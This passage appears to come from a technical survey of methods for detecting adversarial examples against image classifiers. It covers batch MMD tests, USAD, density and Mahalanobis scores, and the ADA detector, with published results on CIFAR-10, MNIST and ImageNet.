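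A batch can also have patterns that no single input has. If cats make up a tenth of the data, a batch of fifty ordinary cat photographs is unusual, though none of the photographs is. For the same reason, a difference between the distributions of clean and adversarial inputs does not prove that each adversarial input lies outside the clean data. Grosse and colleagues argue that the two distributions must differ because the classifier would otherwise label adversarial examples correctly. But an attacker could pick out the rare ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. A batch of these would have an unusual distribution even though each image belongs to the clean data.

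A rejected batch might contain no attack. In one comparison on MNIST, the MMD from the training data was 0.105 for unaltered images, 0.603 for strong FGSM examples and 1.021 for images that had only been blurred. Mirrored digits also had a higher MMD (0.306) than JSMA examples (0.140).

Grosse and colleagues also ran the test separately for each class. This reduced the number of examples the test needed from 100 to 50 for JSMA on MNIST, and from 50 to 10 for FGSM on the malware data. It is unclear whether grouping inputs by source class or by assigned class worked better, because the paper's text contradicts its table of results.

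### Newer batch tests and diffusion scores

The early test failed when Carlini and Wagner repeated it on CIFAR-10 with their own, stronger attack, even with 10,000 images. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) introduced a version of the test called SAMMD, which compares features from the classifier instead of pixels. The paper also found that adversarial examples depend on one another more than clean images do. On CIFAR-10, a measure of this dependence was 13% higher for the strongest FGSM examples tested.

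Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that MMD mainly detects a shift in the average, while attacks also change how features spread out. Their detector takes features from the classifier's penultimate layer and pools all classes together. It first measures the spread of a set $Z$ of $m$ inputs as

$$V(Z)=1-\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(z_i,z_j),$$

where $z_i$ is the feature vector of input $i$ and $k$ is a similarity equal to 1 for identical vectors. The squared difference between the spread of the new batch and that of a clean reference set is the first statistic, called variance discrepancy. A single input has no pairs to compare, so its spread is undefined.

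The second statistic measures how stable the features are under noise. The detector makes 200 noisy copies of each input and computes the covariance matrix of their features, then uses MMD to compare the matrices of the new batch with those of clean inputs. Zhou and colleagues expect noise to change the features of adversarial examples more, because these examples tend to lie near the classifier's decision boundary. USAD combines both statistics, allowing for the correlation between them. It sets the threshold by repeatedly shuffling inputs between the clean and new sets, which limits the false positive rate for clean batches to 5%.

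On CIFAR-10, USAD detected every batch of 10 PGD examples when the changes were at most 4/255 and the attack was made without knowledge of the detector. SAMMD detected 29% of such batches, and 83% of batches of 50. When only 10 of the 50 inputs were adversarial, USAD's detection rate fell to 35% and SAMMD's fell to 5%, which is no better than chance. Variance discrepancy, one of the two statistics USAD combines, detected 78% of these mixed batches on its own, so adding the other statistic reduced performance in this case. Attacks designed to evade USAD also lower its detection rate in small batches.

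A provider could use such a test to monitor incoming traffic, then slow down a suspicious source or send its inputs for closer checks. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank the inputs in a rejected batch by their contribution to the score, but the guaranteed false positive rate applies only to the batch as a whole. The test may also reject a batch because of an ordinary change in the incoming data, if that change alters the same statistics, so the clean reference set must represent the traffic the system receives.

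Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) test single inputs with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from images. Such a model can estimate the gradient $\nabla_x\log p_t(x)$, which points towards more probable images after the addition of noise at level $t$. Their expected perturbation score averages this gradient over many noise levels:

$$\text{EPS}(x)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\big].$$

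They then use MMD to compare the result with the scores of clean images. Averaging over noise levels makes the score less dependent on any one level, but it cannot replace a batch of independent inputs. The score also does not depend on the assigned class. Zhou and colleagues warn that detectors based on diffusion models are vulnerable to attacks that also use diffusion models.

### Errors that lie on the data

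All these detectors need attacks to differ in some way from the overall distribution of the data. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a problem in which an individual adversarial example does not. One class is spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other over a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. They trained a network that made no errors on millions of random test points, but they found misclassified points close to correctly classified ones by searching along the sphere's surface.

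The geometry of high dimensions explains this. If a share $\mu$ of a class is misclassified, the average distance from a random point on the unit sphere to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $d=500$ and one error in ten million, this distance is only about 0.23, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. An attacker can therefore reach an error with a small movement from almost anywhere, even though errors are extremely rare.

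The density is constant over each sphere, so the movement does not change the global density $p(x)$, and no threshold on $p(x)$ can separate the attacked points from clean ones. A correct class-conditional model detects the attacked points because the outer class has no density on the inner sphere.

Real images may behave differently. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found that ordinary attacks on pixels usually produced images off the data manifold, the thin region of the input space where realistic images lie. This agrees with the hypothesis of Song and colleagues. Stutz and colleagues then made adversarial examples that stayed on or near the manifold by altering the code from which a generative model produced an image. They generated one of their datasets, a set of letters, themselves, so they knew its manifold and did not have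 to approximate it.

Both findings can be true, because the attacks search different sets of images. An attacker who can change each pixel separately has no reason to preserve the regularities of natural images. One who changes a generator's code can alter the thickness or angle of a letter and still produce a normal letter. Stutz and colleagues regard the errors found by changing the code as ordinary failures to generalise, which better training can reduce. A global detector would not be expected to reject these normal-looking images, even if the classifier mislabels them.

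### When unfamiliar images receive higher likelihood

Likelihood can also fail in the opposite direction, by being higher for unfamiliar data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Glow needed about 3.5 bits per value to encode CIFAR-10 test images but only about 2.4 for the house numbers, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Over a whole image, the difference is more than 2,000 nats. PixelCNN, the type of model used in PixelDefend, also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers.

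Part of the explanation is that the house-number images have average pixel values similar to CIFAR-10's but vary less around them. A density is often highest near the middle of a distribution, even when almost no data lie there. For example, if each input consists of 3,072 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, random sampling would almost never produce an input close to all zeros. But the all-zero input has a log-density 1,536 nats above the average, and PixelDefend's rule would give it a p-value of 1.

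This is consistent with the PixelDefend results, since pixel attacks usually add irregular detail, which lowers the likelihood. But it means that a high likelihood is poor evidence that an input is normal. An attacker may be able to offset this drop by smoothing other parts of the image. Also rejecting inputs with unusually high likelihoods would catch the all-zero input but miss an attacked image whose total likelihood stays near the average.

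### Checking scores as the change shrinks

To test whether a global detector is enough, a builder can attack the same held-out clean images several times, with a smaller limit on the change each time. At each limit, the builder keeps the attacked images that still fool the classifier and compares their global scores with those of the originals, using a threshold set beforehand on other clean images. Adding random noise of the same size to the originals shows whether the detector responds to the attack or to any disturbance.

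If the detection rate stays high down to the smallest change that still fools the classifier, a detector that models all the data is enough against those attacks. If the scores return to normal for smaller changes while the labels are still wrong, the builder needs information about the assigned class. The share of attacks that succeed at each limit on the size of the change also matters. Images that a tiny change can push into another class may already have been ambiguous, and if there are few of them, missing them may be acceptable.

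The detection results in this comparison come from Zhou and colleagues, who used batches of 50 adversarial examples that had all fooled the classifier. The table gives the percentage of batches that USAD detected, at a false positive rate of about 5%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | ImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
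| FGSM | 81.0 | 84.2 | 98.7 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 96.6 |
| BIM | 21.9 | 98.5 | 100 | 19.6 | 63.4 | 98.9 |
| PGD | 66.3 | 92.5 | 100 | 21.7 | 81.3 | 99.4 |
| CW | 52.8 | 85.0 | 100 | 64.0 | 98.0 | 100 |

At 1/255, a global detector misses most batches from three of the four attacks on ImageNet, even when it examines 50 adversarial inputs together. Testing only at 4/255 would make a global detector seem sufficient. Detection also depends on the classifier. These ImageNet results are for a network called ResNet-50, but when Zhou and colleagues attacked a vision transformer, a different type of network, USAD detected every batch at 1/255.

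Attacks that stay on the data manifold can change many pixels substantially and still produce a normal image, so shrinking the pixel limit will not expose them. To check for them, the builder can search for errors by altering a generative model's latent code, as Stutz and colleagues did, and then score the resulting images with the global detector.

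## Fitting a density for each class in the network's features

When a global detector misses small attacks, the cheapest way to bring in the assigned class is to reuse the classifier. Its later layers reduce a photograph's thousands of pixel values to a few hundred features that already separate the classes, so a simple density may be enough to describe each class. Building the detector takes five steps:

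1. Pass the clean training images through the trained classifier and record the features $f(x)$ at one layer.
2. Group the feature vectors by class.
3. Fit a density $p(f|c)$ to the group for each class $c$.
4. For a new input, read the assigned class $a$ from the classifier and compute the score $-\log p(f(x)|a)$.
5. Reject the input if its score exceeds a threshold set on other clean images.

These steps leave the classifier unchanged and don't require adversarial examples. The main choice is the type of density in step 3. One of the best-known detectors also differs at step 4, which changes what it can detect.

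### Kernel density

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) place a small bell curve on every training example of the assigned class and add up their heights at the new input:

$$\hat K(x)=\sum_{x_i\in X_a}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|f(x)-f(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $X_a$ is the set of training images of class $a$, and $f$ gives the features in the last hidden layer. The sum is large when many training examples lie near the new input. It also grows with the number of examples in the class, so it should be divided by that number when classes differ in size.

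The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the width of each curve. If it is too small, the density has spikes at the training examples and gaps between them, and a new clean image that falls in a gap looks anomalous. If it is too large, the density extends well past the edge of the class, and an attacked image just outside the class scores almost as high as a clean one inside it. With more training examples, the bandwidth can be smaller without leaving gaps.

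Feinman and colleagues expected the density to fail when an altered image lands very near the clean data of its assigned class, so they also measured the network's uncertainty, as how much its output varies over 50 runs with randomly chosen units switched off. A logistic regression, trained on labelled examples of four attacks, combines the two scores. On CIFAR-10 it reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.855 over all the attacks and 0.722 on FGSM alone. Because these figures are for the trained combination, they are weak evidence of how well the density works by itself.

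### Gaussians with a shared covariance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit one multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve over many features) to each class. Every class has its own average $\mu_c$, but all share one covariance matrix:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}f(x_i),\qquad \Sigma=\frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(f(x_i)-\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top,$$

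where $y_i$ is the label of training image $i$, $N_c$ is the number of images in class $c$, and $N$ is the total. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ is

$$D_c(x)=(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

The log-density under class $c$ is $-\tfrac12 D_c(x)$ plus a constant that is the same for every class.

Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance by the form of the classifier's last layer. If features follow this model, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of the same form as a softmax layer's, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. A softmax layer doesn't imply that the features follow this model, though, because other distributions lead to the same form. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each clean test image to the class with the smallest $D_c$ was about as accurate as the network itself, which is more direct support.

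The full detector first shifts the input slightly in the direction that reduces its distance to the nearest class. In the paper's experiments, this shift made clean and unfamiliar inputs easier to separate. At each of several layers, the detector then averages each feature over its positions in the image and computes a distance. It combines these distances in a weighted sum, and a logistic regression learns the weights from clean and attacked images.

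The table gives AUCs for a ResNet (a widely used type of image classifier) on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues compared their detector with a logistic regression that combined the kernel density and the classifier's highest class probability. They trained each detector either on the attack it would face or on FGSM alone.

| Detector | Trained on | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and class probability | Same attack | 0.823 | 0.811 | 0.559 |
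| Kernel density and class probability | FGSM | 0.162 | 0.768 | 0.563 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Same attack | 0.996 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| Mahalanobis distance | FGSM | 0.989 | 0.781 | 0.939 |

The Mahalanobis detector did much better against CW, and training it on FGSM alone lowered its performance only slightly, except against DeepFool. The kernel detector trained on FGSM had an AUC of 0.162 against BIM, which is far worse than chance and means that it usually ranked BIM examples as more normal than clean images.

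### Gaussian mixtures

A class may contain several groups, such as cats seen from the front and from the side. A Gaussian mixture describes it with $K$ bell curves instead of one:

$$p(f|c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ck}\,\mathcal N(f;\mu_{ck},\Sigma_{ck}),\qquad \sum_k w_{ck}=1.$$

This is a single Gaussian when $K=1$, and a kernel density when there is one curve centered on each training example and all the curves have the same weight and width.

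In *When Not to Classify*, Miller and colleagues chose $K$ with the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs a model's fit against a penalty for each parameter. Over 512 features, one more component with a full covariance matrix adds 131,841 parameters. With 5,000 images in a class, adding that component would improve the criterion only if it raised the average log-density by more than 112 nats per image. A component with a diagonal covariance matrix, which ignores correlations between features, has far fewer parameters. Miller and colleagues used full matrices in the penultimate layer and diagonal ones in the earlier max-pooling layers.

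Miller and colleagues also changed the shape of the curves by taking the logarithm of each feature before fitting the mixture. Many layers end in a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero, so a Gaussian gives probability to feature values that can never occur. They report that taking logarithms worked better than either ordinary mixtures or kernels. Zero has no logarithm, so the builder has to handle features that are exactly zero, usually by adding a small constant. These mixtures were part of ADA, a detector that also compares the assigned class with other classes.

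### How much data each class needs

For 512 features, the models make very different demands:

| Model | Numbers to estimate for each class | Numbers shared by all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | None, but it stores every example | 1 (the bandwidth) |
| Gaussians, shared covariance | 512 | 131,328 |
| Gaussian, own covariance | 131,840 | None |
| Three-part mixture, diagonal | 3,074 | None |
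| Three-part mixture, full | 395,522 | None |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, but CIFAR-100 has only 500, too few to invert a separate full covariance for each class without some correction. A covariance shared by all the classes can be estimated from all 50,000 images. Sharing assumes every class varies in the same way, but with hundreds of classes, a shared covariance may be the only full one the data can support. Lee and colleagues' detector did somewhat worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. With the ResNet, when the detector was trained on the CW attack, its AUC against that attack was 0.958 on CIFAR-10 and 0.918 on CIFAR-100.

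Even the class averages become unreliable when there are few examples. If the model is correct, the error in an average estimated from $n$ examples adds about $512/n$ to the squared distance between a new clean image and that average, which is 0.1 with 5,000 examples, 1 with 500 and 51 with ten. The examples used to compute the average also lie closer to it than new images do, so a threshold set on them would reject too many clean inputs.

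Detectors of this type usually need more than ten examples of the assigned class, as Wu, Arora and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*. Their reference set for ImageNet had 10,000 images for 1,000 classes, an average of ten per class. Their detector needs only the nearest clean example of the assigned class. It takes a small attack step from the new input and from that example, and checks whether the two sets of features move in similar directions. It reached an average AUC of 0.986 over five attacks on ImageNet, but its final stage is a classifier trained on attacked images, so it needs labelled attacks in place of some of the clean examples.

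When there are many classes, some will also be nearly the same, such as two similar breeds of dog. An attack that moves an image from one breed to the other leaves it close to the clean data of the class the network assigns it, so even if more data made the density accurate, it would give little evidence against the label.

### The nearest class and the assigned class

People often describe the detector of Lee and colleagues as class-conditional because it fits a Gaussian to each class. But its score at each layer is

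$$\min_c D_c(x),$$

the distance to whichever class is nearest. The label that the classifier gave the input does not appear in it. The assigned-class score would be $D_a(x)$.

A network might label an altered photograph of a cat "dog". At a layer with 10 features, the photograph's squared distance could be 4 to the cat class, 30 to the dog class, and more than 30 to every other class. If the Gaussian model is right, the squared distances of clean images to their own class follow a chi-squared distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, so 5% of them exceed 18.3.

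The nearest-class score is 4. About 95% of clean images are at least that far from their own class, so a detector that uses this score accepts the image. The assigned-class score is 30, which fewer than one clean image in 1,000 would reach, so a detector that uses that score rejects the image. Both detectors use the same fitted averages and covariance. If the classes are equally common, "cat" is $e^{(30-4)/2}$, or about 440,000, times as probable as "dog" under that model, but the nearest-class score does not use this evidence.

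The nearest-class score behaves like a global density. If the classes are equally common, the nearest class is also the most probable under the fitted model, so the earlier bound for generative classifiers applies. Apart from a constant, half the score differs from the negative global log-density by at most $\log C$. For inputs close to only one class, this difference hardly varies, so both scores rank those inputs in the same order. Like other global detectors, this one should therefore miss an altered cat image whose features still look like a cat's.

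The nearest-class and assigned-class scores differ only when the classifier assigns a class that isn't the nearest one under the fitted densities. They match on most clean images, because the nearest class predicts the label well. They also match on an attacked image whose features have moved all the way to the wrong class, and such an image may pass both tests. At the same threshold, an assigned-class detector rejects every input that the nearest-class detector rejects, and some more, much as in the earlier comparison of conditional and global tests.

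The high AUCs in the earlier table show that these attacks, which were made without regard to the detector, produced features that were unusual for every class in at least some layers. They are not evidence that checking the label works, because the detector did not check it.

### When attacked images have a higher density

A score based on the assigned class can also fail. Miller and colleagues report that the kernel density detector gave 80% of CW images on CIFAR-10 a higher density than their originals. Any single threshold that accepts such an original also accepts the altered image. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector could therefore catch at most about 25% of the attacks: the 20% whose density fell, and at most another 5% whose originals it would also reject.

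Feinman and colleagues had found nearly the opposite on CIFAR-10, where 92.4% of CW images had a lower density than the originals. The version of the attack may explain much of the difference. They used the version that limits the number of altered pixels, and its changes had an average $L_2$ size of 2.70. Miller and colleagues found the version that limits the $L_2$ distance to be the hardest to defend against. The networks may also matter, since the one that Feinman and colleagues attacked was only 82.6% accurate on clean images.

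Late layers are prone to this failure because little computation separates them from the classifier's decision. The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the penultimate features. To change the label from $s$ to $a$, the attack has to change those features until $a$ scores higher than $s$. These changes also make the features resemble those of clean images in class $a$, because the network was trained to give such images a high score for $a$.

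In the Gaussian model the connection is exact. If the classes are equally common and the model agrees perfectly with the last layer, then

$$\log\frac{P(a|x)}{P(s|x)}=\frac{D_s(x)-D_a(x)}{2}.$$

Every successful attack must then bring the features closer to the assigned class than to the source class. If the classifier gives the assigned class a probability above 90%, $D_a$ must be at least 4.4 below $D_s$. The distances of 4 and 30 in the example above would be impossible at this layer, but they can occur at an earlier layer or where the Gaussian model and the last layer disagree.

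Feinman and colleagues saw the same movement with kernel densities on MNIST. As BIM altered a digit step by step, the density under the source class fell and the density under the wrong class rose. The two densities usually crossed near the step where the network changed the digit's label. An attack that stops there may leave the features in the sparse region between the classes, where their low density makes the attack detectable. If the attack continues, it can move the features into the middle of the wrong class, where their density may be higher than the original image's density in its own class.

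Rejecting unusually high densities instead would not be safe. When Feinman and colleagues ran BIM on CIFAR-10 images well past the point where the label changed, 98.8% of the images ended with a lower density than the originals, perhaps because their features had overshot the clean data. Only 4.0% had a higher uncertainty. When BIM stopped as soon as the label changed, 76.4% had a lower density and 83.4% had a higher uncertainty. Whether a score rises or falls therefore depends on the attack and on when it stops.

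### What makes the Mahalanobis score work

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted that Lee and colleagues' success had much to do with classes. The features of a softmax classifier tend to spread out from the origin like spokes, one for each class, so the classes should not share a covariance. Kamoi and Kobayashi replaced the class Gaussians with a single Gaussian fitted to all the clean features and used the distance from its centre.

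The task was to tell CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The nearest-class distance and the single-Gaussian distance both had an AUC of 0.939. Combining layers and shifting the input raised both AUCs to 0.991.

Kamoi and Kobayashi then split the 512 features into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the clean data vary along them. Classification was 94.1% accurate with the first nine components and only 20.5% accurate with the other 503. But the other 503 were better for detecting adversarial examples, with an AUC of 0.941 for the nearest-class distance, compared with 0.881 for the first nine.

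Geometry accounts for much of this. Ten class averages span at most nine dimensions. After a suitable rotation and rescaling of the features, the distances to class $c$ and to the centre of all the data are

$$D_c=\sum_{j=1}^{9}(u_j-m_{cj})^2+R,\qquad D_0=\sum_{j=1}^{9}\frac{u_j^2}{1+b_j}+R,\qquad R=\sum_{j=10}^{512}u_j^2.$$

Here $u_j$ is the rescaled feature along direction $j$, $m_{cj}$ is its average for class $c$, and $b_j$ is the variance of the class averages. $R$ contains 503 of the 512 directions and is identical in both distances, so when most of the evidence lies in $R$, knowing the classes can make little difference. With 1,000 classes, the class averages could span all 512 dimensions and $R$ could disappear.

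For adversarial examples, Kamoi and Kobayashi measured how widely the features of FGSM images spread along each principal component. The spread was larger than for clean images, even along components where clean images hardly vary. This suggests that a global score can detect FGSM through $R$, but an attack that looks for the smallest effective change may leave less evidence in $R$. They also found that adding a score based on the classifier's confidence made detection less robust to attacks the detector wasn't trained on.

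Their result also does not show whether using the assigned class helps. They compared the distance to a single Gaussian with the distance to the nearest of several, and both ignore the label. That these two perform equally well is not evidence about $D_a$, which differs from the nearest-class distance exactly when the assigned class is not the nearest one.

### Subtracting the distance to all the data

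The shared term $R$ can hide a wrong label, like the irrelevant variation in the earlier example. With 512 features, the squared distance from a clean image to its own class averages about 512, with a standard deviation of 32. An altered image of a cat with a squared distance of 500 to its source class and 526 to its assigned class would pass even a test based on the assigned-class score, because 526 is within one standard deviation of the average for clean images.

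Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the data:

$$\text{RMD}_c(x)=D_c(x)-D_0(x).$$

This removes $R$. In the example, if the ten classes are evenly spaced, the standard deviation among clean images falls from 32 to about 4, so a gap of 26 becomes easy to see. Up to constants, $\text{RMD}_c$ is $-2$ times the logarithm of the density ratio discussed earlier, with one Gaussian approximating the global density.

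The published detector takes the minimum of $\text{RMD}_c$ over all classes. Subtracting the same $D_0$ from every distance does not change which class is nearest, so the score still does not depend on the assigned class. To test the label, a defender has to use $\text{RMD}_a$. Removing $R$ also discards the evidence that revealed FGSM in Kamoi and Kobayashi's work, so keeping $D_0$ as a second score would be sensible.

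Ren and colleagues tested the method on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data, without any attacks. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 and shown CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.749 to 0.810. The gain could vanish when a network had been pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on the task. One such vision transformer scored 0.944 with the ordinary distance and 0.931 with the relative one. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves few features that do not help tell the classes apart, so there is less to subtract.

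### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has mostly improved the fitted distributions and kept the nearest-class score. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) again found the plain Mahalanobis distance weak on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. Adjusting the covariance matrix raised the plain distance's average AUC from 0.688 to 0.798 over four comparisons with a ResNet-18, and also improved results for the relative distance. These tests also used unfamiliar images rather than adversarial ones, so they show only that the choice of covariance matters a lot.

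*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* gives each class its own covariance and tries to stop bad examples from distorting it. One version estimates the mean and covariance from the subset of examples that forms the tightest cluster, measured by the determinant of the covariance matrix. Another discards individual feature values instead of whole examples. To handle many features, the method first projects them randomly onto fewer dimensions. It did well on CIFAR-10 but did worse than the shared-covariance detector against some attacks on CIFAR-100.

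Its score is the smallest distance to any class, which raises a problem that a shared covariance avoids. When covariances differ, the log-density depends on more than the distance:

$$-2\log p(f|c)=D_c+\log|\Sigma_c|+\text{constant}.$$

If one class spreads twice as widely as another in each of 10 directions, an input equally far from both centres has a squared distance to the wide class only a quarter as large once distances are scaled by each class's spread. The density formula adds 13.9 to the wide class's scaled squared distance to allow for its greater spread. Comparing distances alone omits this term, so wide classes can appear nearest to inputs that do not belong to them.

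Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, fit no covariance at all. They measure the angle between an input's features and each class average, layer by layer, and add up the similarities to each class with weights $\omega_l$:

$$S_c=\sum_l\omega_l\cos\big(f_l(x),\mu_{c,l}\big).$$

The detector flags an input if its highest $S_c$ is too low. Taking the maximum ignores which class the network assigned, but adding up each class's scores across layers first recovers some of the lost information, because there may be no single class that matches an altered image well in both early and late layers.

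On CIFAR-10, against attacks of up to 8/255, the detector caught 80.28% of adversarial examples with one network. Sun and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 82.8% with another network, and give no false positive rate for either. They say the method needs no prior information about attacks, but they chose the threshold that best separated clean images from attacked ones. Using $S_a$ instead of the maximum would test the label directly.

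## Comparing the assigned class with other classes across layers

Two detectors, ADA and JTLA, look for inputs that fit their assigned class too poorly and some other class too well. A blurred photograph of a dog may fit the dog class poorly, but it should not fit any other class well. These detectors can therefore accept it and still reject an adversarially altered photograph of a cat. Both examine several layers of the classifier, because an attack may leave clear evidence in one layer and almost none in another.

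### ADA in a single layer

Miller and colleagues named their detector ADA, for "anomaly detection of attacks". It starts from a density $p(f|c)$ for each class over the features $f$ of one layer, and handles a new input in five steps:

1. Read the assigned class $a$ from the classifier.
2. Compute the input's features and their density under every class.
3. Among the classes other than $a$, pick the one with the highest density. This is the estimated source class, $\hat s$.
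4. Rescale the densities under $a$ and $\hat s$ so that they add up to 1. Call the result $P$.
5. Rescale the classifier's own probabilities for $a$ and $\hat s$ in the same way. Call the result $Q$, and score the input by how much $P$ and $Q$ disagree.

In symbols, with $F_c(x)$ for the classifier's probability of class $c$,

$$P_a=\frac{p(f|a)}{p(f|a)+p(f|\hat s)},\qquad Q_a=\frac{F_a(x)}{F_a(x)+F_{\hat s}(x)},$$

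and $P_{\hat s}=1-P_a$, $Q_{\hat s}=1-Q_a$. The score is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q)=P_a\log\frac{P_a}{Q_a}+P_{\hat s}\log\frac{P_{\hat s}}{Q_{\hat s}}.$$

Suppose the classifier is 99% sure that an altered cat is a dog, while the densities make it 99% likely to be a cat. Then $P=(0.01,0.99)$, $Q=(0.99,0.01)$ and the score is

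$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.99}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.01}\approx 4.5.$$

For a clean photograph of a dog, $P$ and $Q$ should both favour "dog". If they match exactly, both logarithms are zero and so is the score.

The score also depends on how confident the classifier is. If $P$ stays at $(0.01,0.99)$, an attack that only just changes the label, with $Q=(0.51,0.49)$, scores 0.7, while one with $Q=(0.9999,0.0001)$ scores 9.1. Extra confidence therefore makes an attack easier to detect, as long as the features still fit the source class. But a stronger attack usually also moves the features towards the assigned class, which lowers the score.

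The KL divergence depends on the order of $P$ and $Q$. In the reverse order, the most confident of these attacks would score only 4.6. Miller and colleagues put $P$ first because they thought the densities reflected real uncertainty about the class better than the classifier did. This order also detected attacks better in their experiments.

### What the comparison cancels

$P$ depends only on the ratio of two densities. Like the ratio discussed earlier, it is unaffected by variation that the classes share, but it also does not reflect evidence that an input resembles no class.

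Suppose clean images have a log-density of about −500 under their own class, and an input has a log-density of −10,000 under its assigned class and −10,005 under the next best. The input is extremely unusual for both classes, but its density is $e^5$, or about 148, times higher under the assigned class. This gives $P=(0.993,0.007)$. If the classifier is 99% confident, the score is below 0.001, so the input passes.

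A defender who also wants to reject strange inputs can add a separate limit on the density under the assigned class.

### Extending ADA to several layers

The simplest extension computes the score at several layers and keeps the largest. A false alarm at any layer then becomes a false alarm for the whole detector. With three independent layers and a false positive rate of 5% at each, the combined rate would be about 14%, so the designer has to set the threshold on the maximum itself. Typical scores can also differ in size between layers, and a layer with large scores for clean inputs may dominate the maximum. Raghuram and colleagues point out that ADA does not explicitly put the layers' scores on a common scale.

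A second extension allows for uncertainty about the source class and for the classifier's ordinary mistakes. It replaces the single estimate $\hat s$ with a weighted sum over all classes except $a$:

$$\sum_{c\ne a} w_c\,\frac{D_{KL}(P^{(c)}\|Q^{(c)})}{M_{ca}},\qquad w_c=\frac{p(f|c)}{\sum_{c'\ne a}p(f|c')}.$$

Here $P^{(c)}$ and $Q^{(c)}$ compare class $c$ with the assigned class, and $M_{ca}$ is the share of clean inputs from class $c$ that the classifier labels $a$. If the classifier labels 5% of clean cat images "dog" and 0.1% "ship", the score multiplies a disagreement between "cat" and "dog" by 20 and one between "cat" and "ship" by 1,000.

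This weighting reduces false alarms on natural mistakes, but it also reduces the score of an attack that makes the classifier label a cat as a dog. Miller and colleagues chose each target class at random, so most of their attacks crossed between classes that the classifier seldom confuses. An attacker who always chose the most easily confused class would benefit from the lower weight.

The final version of ADA fits densities to pairs of features instead of to all the features in a layer at once. A layer with 400 features has 79,800 pairs. ADA computes the weighted score for each pair, gives more influence to features with large connections to the next layer, and averages the results. It then takes the maximum over layers. This is meant to catch attacks that disturb only a few features, because a joint density of all 400 might hide their effect. A density over two features also takes much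 less data to estimate than one over 400, which may account for some of the improvement.

### How well ADA detects attacks

Miller and colleagues tested ADA on a small MNIST network with 98.1% accuracy and a 16-layer CIFAR-10 network with 89.5%. The attacks did not take the detector into account. For the "noisy" tests, Miller and colleagues added random noise with the same average and variance as FGSM's changes to clean images, and retrained the classifier and densities on noisy images. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for detecting FGSM.

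| Detector | MNIST | MNIST, noisy | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density, assigned class only | 0.975 | 0.875 | 0.827 |
| ADA, kernel density, one layer | 0.970 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| ADA, Gaussian mixture, one layer | 0.992 | 0.870 | Not reported |
| ADA, maximum over layers | Not reported | 0.957 | 0.876 |
| ADA, maximum over layers, weighted for confusion | 0.989 | 0.955 | 0.924 |

The first two rows give the fairest test of comparing the assigned class with other classes, because both detectors use kernel densities in the penultimate layer. Comparing classes made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 or ordinary MNIST. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from other changes. Using kernel densities in three layers gave 0.857, replacing the kernel in the penultimate layer with a Gaussian mixture gave 0.876, the weighting gave 0.924, and the version based on pairs of features gave 0.927.

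Comparing classes helped much more when clean images were noisier than expected. In one test, Miller and colleagues trained everything on ordinary MNIST digits but added noisy digits to the clean test images. The kernel density detector's AUC fell to 0.783, while ADA with the same kind of density reached 0.920. This is probably because noise makes a digit less typical of its own class without making it typical of another. The kernel detector flags such digits, but ADA is less likely to because it also checks whether another class fits better.

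Pairs of features helped most against JSMA, which alters only a few pixels. On MNIST, they raised the AUC from 0.940 for the weighted version to 0.989. That is higher than the 0.97 from the simple test described earlier, which counts white regions.

Against CW on CIFAR-10, the final version had an AUC of 0.911. It detected 81% of attacks at a false positive rate of 12%, less than half the rate that the detector from *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* needed. At a false positive rate of 28%, it detected 96%. But even a 12% false positive rate means rejecting about one clean image in eight, which many systems could not accept.

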